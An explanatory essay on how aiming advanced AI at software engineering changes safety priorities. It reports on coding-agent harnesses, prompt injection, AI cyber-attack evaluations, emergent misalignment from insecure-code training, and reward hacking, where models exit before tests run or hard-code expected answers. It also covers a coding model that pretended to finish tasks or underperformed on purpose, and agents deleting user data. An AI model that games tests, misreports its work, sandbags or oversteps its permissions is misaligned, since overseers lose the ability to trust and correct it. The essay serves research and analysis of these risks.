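# How making software engineering the main goal of advanced AI changes safety priorities

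## What does it mean to aim AI at software engineering, and who is doing it?

Software engineering is the work of designing, writing, testing and maintaining computer programs. Since about 2025, several leading AI companies have made automating that work one of their main goals. Their products are coding agents, which are AI models that read and edit files, run commands and work through a software task over many steps. The field's older and better-known goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means a system competent across the range of human mental abilities, not only in one trade such as programming.

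The goals of automating software engineering and building AGI are hard to separate. Most of the companies that put code first also want AGI, and some of them think code is the quickest way to get there. Still, the choice of what to build first affects what can go wrong first. A coding agent acts on somebody's computer, often with that person's passwords and permissions, and the programs it writes may go on to run a bank's website or train the next AI model. These risks call for different safeguards than those for a chatbot that gives bad advice about a divorce.

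### From a request to running software

Early AI coding tools finished the line a programmer was typing. *The Rise of AI-Native Software Engineering* (Alenezi, 2026), a review of 48 studies, describes how the question then became whether a system can "deliver a working, reviewable change". In 2023, the benchmark SWE-bench tested models on 2,294 real problem reports from the code-hosting site GitHub, and the best model at the time solved about 2% of them.

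The effort to do better produced the coding agent. A language model only produces text, so a surrounding program, called the harness, turns some of that text into actions. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools, and sends it to the model. The model replies with either a final message to the user or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. If it requests a tool call, the harness carries it out, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model replies without requesting a tool call, and a single user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

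Anthropic's manual for its coding agent, *How Claude Code works*, gives a simple example. A user types "fix the failing tests" (tests are small programs that check whether a larger program behaves as it should). The agent runs the tests, reads the error messages, searches for the relevant files, reads and edits them, and runs the tests again. If something still fails, the new error message goes into the prompt and the agent tries again.

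Whatever the agent reads ends up in the same prompt as the user's instructions. The loop depends on this, because the error messages guide the edits. But it also allows prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or file to redirect an agent that reads it.

Claude Code can run any command that its user could, including commands that delete files or install software. Users can restrict this with permission settings or with a sandbox, a computing environment that limits which files, networks and credentials an agent can access. Without effective limits, an agent has more opportunity for overstepping, which means acting beyond the authority the user gave it, usually to finish the task. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it, so a user can reverse a bad edit, but Anthropic warns that this does not work for actions on remote systems such as databases.

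In most software teams, an agent's edit goes through several steps before it reaches the public. The agent, or the person using it, opens a pull request, which is a proposed set of code changes to be reviewed before joining the main codebase. Automatic tests run on the proposal, a reviewer reads it, and somebody with the right permission merges it. A build system then turns the code into a working program, along with its dependencies, the outside code it needs to run. Some build systems also attach provenance, a verifiable record of where the software came from and how it was built. Finally, deployment puts the program on servers or customers' devices. The tests, the reviewer and the build system can therefore catch a coding agent's mistake before it hurts people. They can also catch sabotage, meaning deliberate harm to the developer's or user's work by a model that appears to help. Software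 teams set up these checks when people wrote the code, at human speed.

### Narrow product, narrow target, narrow abilities

A coding-first strategy can be called "narrow" because of its product, its training or the model itself, and any one of these can be narrow without the others. The distinction matters because it is natural to expect some safety from narrowness.

Claude Code started out as a narrow product, meaning one that a company builds and sells for a single use, in this case software development. Fortune (2026) reported that by January 2026, people who had never written a line of code were using it to book theatre tickets and file their taxes. The model didn't have to be retrained for this, because many ordinary chores consist of reading files, visiting websites and running commands, which the agent could already do for programmers.

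A narrow training target is a decision about what a model should be good at, including what data it trains on, what tasks it practises and what scores count as progress. Magic, a San Francisco startup, has been unusually open about its target. Its *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) states the company's goal as the best model for "coding and autonomous AI R&D" and lists low-priority subjects, including local news, sports and facts about notable people.

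Aiming a model at a narrow target does not guarantee narrow abilities, because of transfer, the spread of a skill or behaviour from the tasks a model was trained on to other tasks. Only testing the finished model can show what it is able to do. Magic, for example, estimated how much more computing power the recipe behind DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese open model, needs to predict unseen text as well as Magic's recipe does. It needs about 48 times as much for private code, about 120 times for computer science papers, 29 times for physics papers and 21 times for mathematics papers. Some of this must come from general improvements in training method that would help with any text, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the gain in physics comes from learning code. They do suggest that a model aimed at code can still get a good deal better at physics.

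Much of the disagreement about whether a coding goal is safer comes from two meanings of "narrow". It can mean that a system has few abilities outside coding, or only that it is sold for coding. The argument that a coding system needs no testing for help with biological weapons is reasonable in the first case, but in the second the model may still have the dangerous knowledge. Several AI companies promise stronger safeguards when a model reaches a given level of dangerous ability, called a capability threshold, regardless of what the model is sold for. Training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can also produce harmful behaviour in many other areas, which researchers call emergent misalignment.

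### Why code?

One technical reason to aim AI at software engineering is that code is easy to score. Developers now train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, something scores the attempt, and the training process makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Scoring an essay or a piece of legal advice is slow, and people disagree about the score, but a computer can run a program and check whether it passes its tests. In *poolside's journey to AGI*, Wang, Zinov and colleagues describe how their company, Poolside, uses this kind of automatic scoring. It runs millions of practice environments based on open-source software, where the model gets immediate feedback from the tools that build and test the code.

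This feedback is useful only if the model can act on it. Gehring, Zheng and colleagues (2025) note in *RLEF* that leading models struggled to improve a program step by step, compared with simply making several independent attempts. They used reinforcement learning to train models to use the results of running their code. But a set of automatic tests covers only what its author thought to test, and a model may learn reward hacking, which means scoring well on the automatic check without doing what the task's author wanted.

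AI companies also have a financial reason to focus on software engineering, since businesses already spend heavily on it and will pay to make it faster. According to a June article in Fortune (2026), Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, tells buyers to compare its cost with what an engineer would have cost to do the same work. That comparison favors the seller. By contrast, business users of Claude who don't code spend under $75 a month on average, according to Anthropic's filing for a stock market listing, as reported in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026).

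Investors are valuing AI coding companies highly. Stanciuc (2026), in *Cognition raises over $3B at a $78B valuation*, reports that Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, tripled its valuation to $78 billion between May and December 2026. By then its revenue was running at more than $1.4 billion a year, up from $900 million in September. The valuation is about 56 times that revenue, so it mostly reflects expected growth. In August, SpaceX bought Cursor, a rival, for $60 billion.

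The last reason is that AI companies write a lot of software themselves. A good coding agent helps their own engineers, and a good enough one might take over much of their work. That would be automated AI research, in which AI systems do the engineering and experiments that produce better AI systems. Fast Company's *Why AI labs are betting big on AI coding* suggests that this may be the main motive, rather than revenue. Mowshowitz (2026) lends this some support in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, which interprets the same listing documents as showing that "closing the loop", AI that improves AI, is the core of Anthropic's business plan.

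These motives do not all favour an equally narrow model. A company that only wanted revenue from programmers could be content with a model that does nothing but program. Automating AI research also requires reading papers, choosing experiments and judging what the results mean, so a developer with that ambition has a reason to hope that its coding model will not stay narrow.

### OpenAI drops its "side quests"

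OpenAI's shift in 2026 is the clearest case of a large developer reordering its priorities around code. In December 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" and told staff to concentrate on ChatGPT, the company's general chatbot. By mid-March, the company was focusing on coding and business customers. Fidji Simo, then the head of applications, told a company-wide meeting, "We cannot miss this moment because we are distracted by side quests," according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Quartz. Simo described Anthropic's success with businesses and developers as a "wake-up call". By then, OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, had more than two million weekly users, about four times as many as in January.

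A week or so later, OpenAI announced the end of Sora, its video-generation app, and said ChatGPT would not generate video either. It also gave up on handling purchases inside ChatGPT, as Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* recounts. By May it had shelved a planned adult mode and halted its science programme, OpenAI for Science. That month it put ChatGPT, Codex and its service for outside developers into one product organisation under its president, Greg Brockman. The Next Web's *OpenAI merges ChatGPT and Codex under Greg Brockman* quotes him explaining that the company's computing power was "not enough for even a personal assistant and the Codex line."

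The reasons on record for OpenAI's narrower focus are scarce computing power, competition and a coming stock market listing. Any safety benefit was mostly a side effect, and it is not obvious that the change made OpenAI's products safer on balance. Axios points out that closing Sora removed a category of copyright and safety problems, but also that agents acting on a user's behalf raise untested questions of liability.

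As OpenAI cut down its list of projects, it also widened Codex from a coding agent into a general one. Heath (2026) interviewed Codex's leaders for *Inside OpenAI's super app plan* in the week that Sora closed. Thibault Sottiaux, the head of Codex, expected agents to change all office and knowledge work within six months, as they had changed engineering. OpenAI planned to bring the Codex agent to ChatGPT's 900 million users without their having to learn anything new.

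### The companies that started with code

Anthropic got there earlier, partly by design and partly by luck. The lucky part was Claude Code, which Cherny built as a side project. So many of Anthropic's engineers took it up that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked whether Cherny was forcing them to, according to Bloomberg's *The Surprise Hit That Made Anthropic Into an AI Juggernaut* (2026). *Boris Cherny on Claude Code*, a third-party summary and so a less reliable source, describes a planned order of work on the models: coding first, then the use of other software tools, then the operation of a whole computer. If that is right, Anthropic always meant coding to be a first step. The same summary dates Claude Code's public release to February 2025 and the first sharp rise in its use to that May, when stronger models came out.

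Magic has had the most explicit theory of why code should come first. In Sequoia Capital's *Founder Eric Steinberger on Magic's Counterintuitive Approach to Pursuing AGI*, an interview from about 2024, Steinberger called an AI software engineer "the minimum viable AGI, because then it creates everything else". He reasoned that a good enough AI software engineer could do everyone's job at Magic, which is to build better AI. On this view, there is no need to teach a model to make videos, and Steinberger said Magic would not train something like OpenAI's Sora. OpenAI gave up Sora about two years later, for more practical reasons.

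Poolside, founded in April 2023, reached a plan similar to Magic's by a different argument. It expects its coding model to grow into a general system, whereas Magic expects its model to build one. In *Poolside's journey to AGI*, Warner and Kant argue that long, complex software projects require reasoning, planning and a model of the world, so a system that masters them will have much of what makes up human intelligence. The last step in their plan is to extend these capabilities "beyond software to all other fields".

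Poolside has since released coding models. Its Laguna S 2.1, from July 2026, solved 70.2% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, while the much larger Kimi K3 solved 88.3% (Poolside, *Introducing Laguna S 2.1*, 2026). A month later the chipmaker Nvidia agreed to pay $6 billion to license the software Poolside uses to build its models, and to offer jobs to 109 Poolside employees. The founders stayed, and Dina (2026) notes in *Nvidia pays $6bn for Poolside's model factory* that the licence is non-exclusive. Others who obtain a developer's methods may be free to use them for a different target.

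None of these companies is trying to build a system that can only program, and by the spring of 2026 the largest two were extending their coding agents to other work. Anthropic had Claude Cowork, which Heath describes as a form of Claude Code that requires no understanding of coding. The Next Web reported in May that OpenAI planned to extend Codex first to productivity tasks beyond coding, and then to fold ChatGPT into it. "Coding first" fairly describes where these companies put their effort, but it understates what their models can do. Office chores are arguably close to what a coding agent already does, since they also involve files, websites and commands. Success at them is therefore weaker evidence of ability in less similar work, such as planning a laboratory experiment.

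## Does a system built to write code stay narrow?

Several writers argue that an AI system that deals only with code should be safer than one that deals with everything, because a model that knows nothing about viruses can't help anyone make one, and a model that knows nothing about people will have trouble deceiving them. These writers differ about which part of the system has to be narrow.

### The case for restricting the domain

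The engineer K. Eric Drexler defines a system's narrowness by its task. His *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) argues that people could get the benefits of highly capable AI from a collection of services, each doing a bounded job such as translating a document or designing a chip, without building a single agent with long-range goals of its own. Such a service may know a great deal, including about people, as a good translator must. The safety comes from limits on the job and on the time and resources available for it.

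Anthony Aguirre is a physicist who runs the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk. His *Keep the Future Human* (2025) argues that AI becomes most dangerous when it is highly intelligent, autonomous and general at once, and that developers should build tools that lack at least one of these properties. Aguirre would accept a system that is brilliant at programming and poor at everything else, even if it worked fairly independently. His argument depends more on what the finished system can do than on its training data.

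The strictest proposal restricts the training data as well. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, describes "STEM AI", a model trained only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. Its developers would also use transparency tools, which show what goes on inside a model, to check that it isn't reasoning about anything else. It would have no detailed picture of human behaviour, so it would be much less able to trick the people overseeing it. Hubinger also suspects that a system that learns to model agents, such as people, is more likely to become an agent itself.

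Hubinger acknowledges weaknesses in the STEM AI approach. Leaving people out of the training data doesn't give a model good goals, and a very capable STEM AI might still pursue aims that put it in conflict with humans. It could also keep to its permitted subjects but build another model that doesn't. It couldn't help make later AI systems safe, because that work requires thinking about people. The technology it produces might therefore make advanced AI easier to build without making it easier to control.

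The worry about one model building another is much more pressing for a coding system than for one that predicts protein shapes. Magic says it plans for its AI software engineer to build better AI.

Today's coding agents don't come close to meeting Hubinger's condition on data. Their users describe what they want in ordinary language, and the code they learn from comes with comments, manuals and arguments between programmers. Drexler's condition is easier to meet, since a company can give a limited job to an agent trained on all kinds of text. Only testing what the agents can do will show whether they meet Aguirre's condition.

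### From fixing bugs to exploiting them

Attacking computers is the dangerous ability most likely to come with programming skill. A vulnerability is a mistake in a program that an outsider can use to make it misbehave, and an exploit is the code or input that does this. To repair a vulnerability, a programmer has to read unfamiliar code, work out how it handles strange inputs, run it and learn from the errors. An attacker does nearly all of this too. The trial-and-error loop a coding agent uses to fix a failing test also suits writing exploits, because in both cases the agent can see at once whether its latest attempt worked.

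Anthropic did not explicitly train Claude Mythos Preview, a model it announced on 7 April 2026, for cyber skills, according to the blog post *claude mythos cybersecurity capabilities* (2026). The post says Anthropic's red team, the staff who look for dangerous uses of its models, described these skills as "a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy". Anthropic was most worried by the model's ability to turn a vulnerability into a building block for an attack and then combine several blocks into a complete attack, according to *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026). It therefore held back a general release and, through a programme called Project Glasswing, gave the model to selected organisations, which used it to find and repair weaknesses in their own software.

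Anthropic knows how it trained the model, so its account deserves some weight. But Anthropic attributes the skill to code, reasoning and autonomy together. To measure how much came from code, someone would have to train one model with the coding practice and another without it.

The best outside evidence on how far the skill extends comes from *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, by the British government's AI Security Institute. One of its two kinds of test uses capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to break into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. No model could complete the expert-level challenges before April 2025, and Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time.

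The other tests use cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. One range, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps, from first exploring a company's network to taking it over completely. The institute estimates that this would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, though it averaged 22 steps per attempt. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

The AI Security Institute kept testing as models improved. Its May update, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, covers a newer version of Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In December, it published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), which covers tests on a much harder range.

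| Date of report | Model | Simulated network | Complete takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 attempts |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Cooling Tower | none |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
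| December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | none |
| December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

Unlike the earlier ranges, Zero Energy has no weak path planted for the model to find, and its network follows many of the practices that security experts recommend. It took five months to build, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra's median time was 15.4 hours, at a cost of $168, and its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both successful models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and made or repaired their own tools, all of which is ordinary work for a software engineer.

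These results overstate the danger from the public versions of the models, because the institute tested them with their cyber safeguards switched off. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. On the earlier ranges, the models also began with access to the network and were not penalized for setting off alarms. A real company with a good security team would be a harder target, but it is unclear how much harder.

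The institute also measures progress by the length of task that a model can complete 80% of the time, based on estimates of how long each task would take a human expert. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat that trend too. Using results from METR, a research non-profit, the institute calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months for software engineering. One would expect such similar rates if the same underlying skill drove both, but the similarity is only weak evidence of this, since any two abilities that benefit from general progress in AI will tend to rise together.

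Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) estimated that Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the previous trend in cyber capabilities, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and that GPT-5.5 was 2 to 3 months ahead. Epoch, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence and combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure exploit writing, into a single index. Some sceptics had thought that Anthropic was exaggerating Mythos Preview's capabilities, because GPT-5.5 seemed about as good at cyber tasks and its release hadn't led to a catastrophe. Some of the early comparisons had used a weaker, unfinished version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5.

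The sceptics' case is stronger for finding vulnerabilities than for exploiting them. At 21 notable organisations, the number of publicly recorded serious vulnerabilities was 142% above the 2025 average in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. This increase may not show a leap in ability, because Project Glasswing also came with up to $100 million in usage credits, and earlier models might have found many of the same bugs with that much money behind them. In curl, a heavily audited piece of software that other AI tools had already searched, Mythos Preview found only one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at discovery. This is hardly reassuring about narrowness, because it means ordinary models could find holes in software before anyone announced a dangerous model.

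### A coding model takes a general model's tests

Mythos Preview and the Astra models are general-purpose systems, so their cyber skills are weak evidence about a model specialised for code. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025), an account of the model's safety tests and safeguards, is more useful because OpenAI built that model for long programming tasks and did not plan to offer it in any general chat product.

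OpenAI still ran its usual chat tests, which check whether a model produces forbidden content in conversation. The coding model did about as well as its general counterpart, GPT-5.1-thinking, or better. But OpenAI said it did not think these tests reflected the real-world risk of a coding model, and it devoted much of the card to other kinds of risk. Among other things, it tested whether the model would refuse to write malware and resist prompt injection, and it described the sandbox around the agent.

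The most distinctive new test measures whether an agent avoids destroying data. A harmless-sounding instruction like "clean the folder" can lead an agent to run a command that permanently deletes files. OpenAI had noticed that its Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they encountered edits the user had made during a task. During training, it therefore added a simulated user who kept making conflicting edits, and rewarded the model for leaving them alone. It then wrote the new test to check whether this had worked. A chat model has no comparable way to destroy a user's work, so a developer that only reused its chatbot's safety tests would have missed the problem.

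The old risks remained, however. OpenAI treated this coding model as "High" in biology and chemistry under its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets its capability thresholds, and applied the same safeguards as for GPT-5. The biology test results support this decision.

| Test | What it asks | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 350 questions about problems in laboratory work | above the experts' median | 22.1% (median) |
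| ProtocolQA, open-ended | 108 questions about errors in published procedures | below both expert scores | 42% (median), 54% (consensus) |
| Tacit knowledge | details that are obscure to anyone outside the field | 77% | 80% (consensus) |
| TroubleshootingBench | 156 questions about procedures not available online | 40%, if refusals count as correct | 36.4% (80th percentile) |

On the tacit knowledge test, the coding model scored highest of the models compared. Its weakest result was on errors in published procedures, where every model OpenAI tested fell short of the experts. None of these tests measures whether someone could make a weapon with the model's help. Still, if OpenAI had skipped them because its customers only wanted code, it wouldn't have known that the coding model it was selling had close to expert knowledge of biological laboratory work.

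The model refused every prompt in another set of biology questions, about the stages of creating a biological threat. OpenAI added these refusals as a safeguard, so they don't show that the model lacked the knowledge. If the safeguard failed, the model could provide any such knowledge it has.

The card also shows that in two generations of OpenAI's models, the coding version did better than the general one at simulated attacks on networks. The comparison is rough, since only four scenarios have results for all the relevant models. A model passed a scenario if it succeeded at least once in 16 tries. GPT-5 passed none of the four and GPT-5-Codex passed two. GPT-5.1 passed one and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max passed all four.

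An outside firm, Irregular, got a different result. In its tests, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was similar to GPT-5 or slightly worse. Both models solved 17 of 18 easy challenges. The coding model solved 9 of 17 medium challenges and none of the 6 hard ones, while GPT-5 solved 11 medium challenges and 1 hard one. The most likely reason for the difference is compaction, which lets the model keep working after its prompt has filled up. OpenAI credits compaction with much of the model's improvement at cyber tasks, and Irregular didn't make full use of it. If OpenAI is right, the coding model's advantage in hacking came largely from its ability to keep working on long tasks, which a developer of coding agents will try to improve.

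In November 2025, OpenAI judged the model to be below "High" in cybersecurity but said it expected models to reach that level soon. A year later it rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical", the next level up. A developer that wrote its safety plan while coding models were still weak at hacking would have had to rewrite it within months.

This model was a narrow product, and only part of its training was narrow. The underlying reasoning model was trained on mathematics, research, medicine and general computer use as well as software engineering, so its knowledge of biology may come entirely from sources other than code. The case shows that specialising a broad model leaves much of its breadth in place, but we can't infer from it what a model trained only on code would know.

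### Bad behaviour that spreads from code

Even if a coding model had few dangerous abilities outside programming, its developer would still need to know how it behaves there. Researchers discovered emergent misalignment, in which narrow training leads to harmful behaviour in other areas, by training models on code. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes the experiment, which Jan Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 and later published in *Nature*. They took models that already had safety training and fine-tuned them, or trained them further, on a small dataset of programming answers containing security holes. The models learned to write insecure code, but they also began to give toxic and harmful answers to general questions, which the new training had not covered.

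In control experiments, fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect, so practice at programming was not the cause. Fine-tuning on insecure code that the dataset presented as educational did not have it either. The faulty programs were the same, so the difference lay in what they implied about the assistant that wrote them. Showing a student an example of bad code is part of an assistant's job, unlike slipping it to a customer. A natural interpretation is that training on code slipped to customers teaches a model something about what sort of assistant it is, and the model then applies that lesson elsewhere.

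The effect was strongest in GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's general models, and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a Chinese open model specialised for programming. Specialisation evidently did not protect the Qwen model. But that model could also hold a conversation, so it was far from the model without human knowledge that Hubinger had in mind.

Many researchers have since produced emergent misalignment in other ways. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) collected 49 datasets from this literature and closely related work, and researchers had reported that 41 of them cause the effect. Most of the collection comes from papers that set out to produce emergent misalignment, so it doesn't show how often narrow datasets in general cause it. For 30 of the 41, there are matching good answers to the same prompts, which experimenters can use to separate the effect of the bad answers from the effect of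 training on one subject. The collection also includes datasets that teach flattery or invented facts, and the accompanying benchmark measures those two behaviours directly. If a model trained to flatter then flatters on the benchmark, that isn't evidence that misalignment has spread to other behaviour.

The spread has more than one possible explanation, each with different implications for a code-only model. One is that a model learns many characters from human writing, including villains, and bad training examples push it towards a villain. A model that had never read about people would then have fewer villains to imitate. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* offers another explanation, that narrow fine-tuning wears away earlier safety training. On that account, a code-only model might still go wrong, and if its developer had never given it general safety training, there would be little for fine-tuning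 to remove.

*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) trained models from scratch on two invented worlds made of related concepts and tasks, with no natural language. Emergent misalignment followed the same broad pattern there as it does in language models. Misalignment may therefore spread because neural networks apply what they learn on one task to others that they represent in a similar way, and it may not depend on models having read about fictional villains. However, the invented worlds are very simple, and the experimenters chose what counted as "misalignment" in them. The method's main advantage is that researchers can change what a model learns first, which would be far too expensive with a full-sized language model. A version of the experiment could compare models whose initial training was narrow with models whose initial training was broad.

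### When cheating is the easiest way to pass

No developer would deliberately train a product on insecure code. Reward hacking is a more realistic cause of the same result, because it can arise in the ordinary training of a coding model. In November 2025, Anthropic published a study of whether a model that learns to cheat in coding environments also behaves worse in other ways. Others have since built smaller versions of the experiment.

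*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes an experiment that used 103 programming problems whose tests had been changed so that the expected answers were wrong. The model could therefore pass only by cheating. For example, it could make the program exit before the tests ran, so that no failure appeared, or recognise the test inputs and return the expected answers. Reinforcement learning made these tricks increasingly common. For comparison, the experimenters trained other models in a version of the environment without the loopholes. Learning to cheat led to misalignment, as training on insecure code does.

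It isn't clear how far the cheating itself spreads beyond code. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, says recent evidence suggests that reward hacking is highly generalisable. *Countdown-Code* (2026), which studies models that can edit both a program and its tests, calls the spread of reward hacking beyond code an open question, and says nobody has studied how it arises naturally in mathematical reasoning. These statements conflict less than they seem to, because a model that cheats on one programming test may well cheat on another, or become less honest in conversation, but that doesn't show whether it would exploit a flawed marking scheme in mathematics or law.

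Commercial models show hints of the problem too. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had broadly similar rates of deception to GPT-5. In some tasks, though, the coding model more often pretended to have finished the work or deliberately underperformed. According to OpenAI's system card, Apollo thought this might reflect a greater tendency to reward hacking. We would expect this pattern if heavy training on automatic tests had side effects, but Apollo compared finished models and could not trace the difference to a cause.

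Closing the loopholes is the obvious remedy, but it is never complete because a company that runs millions of practice environments can't inspect each one by hand. Other remedies are meant to stop the cheating from spreading. They build on Betley's control experiment, in which training on insecure code was harmless when the code had an innocent purpose. If a developer tells the model during training that exploiting a test is acceptable, doing so needn't imply anything bad about the model. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) uses five versions of such a message. The most permissive asks the model to hack whenever it can, because this will help the developers find flaws in their environments. The harshest says that only dangerously misaligned AIs would ever do it. A model that cheats despite the harshest message has acted as a dangerous AI would,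 by the developer's own description, so that message may be less safe than it sounds.

The timing and form of the message seem to matter. *Shallow Beliefs* tried to give a model the permissive view in advance by training it on about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model still became misaligned when it later learned to cheat. One possible reason, which the title suggests, is that the model picked up the documents' view without applying it to its own conduct.

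Another approach changes the model's internal state. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) looks for a direction in a coding agent's internal activity that corresponds to reward hacking, then pushes the activity the other way. The work covers one model and one main testing environment, and it treats cheating as a single direction when it may be more complicated. Some general-purpose remedies for erratic behaviour may also be unsafe to apply afterwards. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) warns that consistency training, which rewards a model for behaving the same way across different situations, can make a bad tendency harder to remove.

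These findings give developers who put coding first a reason to test how their models behave on tasks unrelated to code. They don't imply that all coding models become misaligned, and the secure-code controls suggest that training on honest work is fairly safe. The risk depends on how often training rewards cheating, which outsiders usually can't see.

### What a model trained only on code would have to show

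Of the three senses of "narrow" in the previous section, the evidence counts most against the narrow product. A company can sell a model purely for programming and still have to treat it as a biological risk, as OpenAI did. The evidence is slightly more favorable to a narrow training target, which changes what a model is best at but doesn't reliably confine its abilities or bad habits to that target. These experiments don't refute the arguments of Aguirre and Hubinger, which would still apply to a system with narrow abilities that could do little besides program. But nobody has shown that a competitive coding agent can be that limited.

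To find out whether training only on code keeps a model narrow, a developer would need to train two models with the same method and computing power, one on code alone and the other on the usual mixture of data. Both would then take the same tests in biology, persuasion and cyber-attack. If the code-only model programmed about as well but did far worse at biology and persuasion, restricting the data would have made it somewhat safer. The developer could then fine-tune both models on insecure code, or let both learn to cheat on faulty tests, and see whether the bad behaviour spread less in the code-only model.

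Even if a coding system stayed as narrow as is plausible, the risk of cyber-attack would remain, because exploits are programs and finding flaws in code is part of maintaining it. A developer could try to remove examples of attacks from the training data. But if Anthropic is right that these skills follow from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, a system good enough at programming would work out many of the attacks itself.

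"Only code" is also hard to define. Programs for analysing genomes contain a fair amount of biology, and programs for targeting advertisements contain a theory of what people will click on. Stripping out the comments and discussions would remove much of the human material, but also the explanations of what the code is for. A model that had never seen ordinary language could not understand a request to fix the checkout page. The developer would have to put some language back and test how much knowledge of people came with it.

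A coding agent that can search the web or read a folder of scientific papers is less limited by gaps in its training data than a model working from memory. A code-only model that fails a virology exam on its own might pass it with a search engine. The tests would therefore have to cover the whole agent, with the tools and access that its customers will give it.

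## How could automated programming speed up AI development itself?

A narrow coding model can still have broad effects because it can program other AI models. How much this speeds up AI development depends partly on how much of that work consists of writing and running code.

### From better code to better models

Suppose a researcher suspects that a model would learn faster if it saw its training data in a different order. To test this, someone has to write a program that trains two small models, one with each order, then run it on a cluster of computers, fix it when it crashes and compare the results. If the new order works better, and still does with larger models, the company uses it to train its next big model. That model is better at many things, including programming, so it can write the code for the next experiments faster or with fewer mistakes.

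A coding agent can write the program for an experiment without having any ideas about training. If it takes ten minutes instead of two days, the researcher can test more ideas in a month. But the experiment's two small models take as long to train as before, and someone still has to decide which ideas are worth testing.

Some of the code that agents write also saves computing power. Anthropic gives each new model a program that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the program run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. Anthropic warns against expecting a 52-fold speedup in real training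 programs, which have much less waste to remove. The rise from 3 to 52 on the same task is better evidence of how much the models have improved at this work.

### A superhuman coder is not yet a researcher

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has tried to define the stages of this process. The best known, from the scenario *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), is the "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task that the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, but much faster and more cheaply.

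The group now uses a closely related milestone, the Automated Coder. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines it as the point when such a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The definition depends only on which loss would be worse for the company, so a company could reach this point with all its engineers still employed.

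A superhuman coder could build almost any experiment it was asked for, but it might not be able to tell which experiments are worthwhile. An automated researcher would also need this kind of research judgement, which people in the field often call taste. It includes making sense of unclear results and giving up on dead ends. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues call their milestone for this the Superhuman AI Researcher. Their *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) places it roughly where a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers in the world without AI.

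### Why faster coding may not mean much faster research

If AI does only part of a job, the rest of the job limits how much time it can save. Let f be the share of the work that AI takes over and s the factor by which it speeds up that share. Then

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Here, (1 − f) is the time the remaining work takes, and f/s is the time the automated part takes. If coding is half the work and becomes 10 times faster, a project that used to take 100 days now takes 55, with 50 for everything else and 5 for coding. That is about 1.8 times faster. Even if coding took no time, the project would still need 50 days, so it could never go more than twice as fast.

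| Share automated (f) | Whole speed-up if that part is 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

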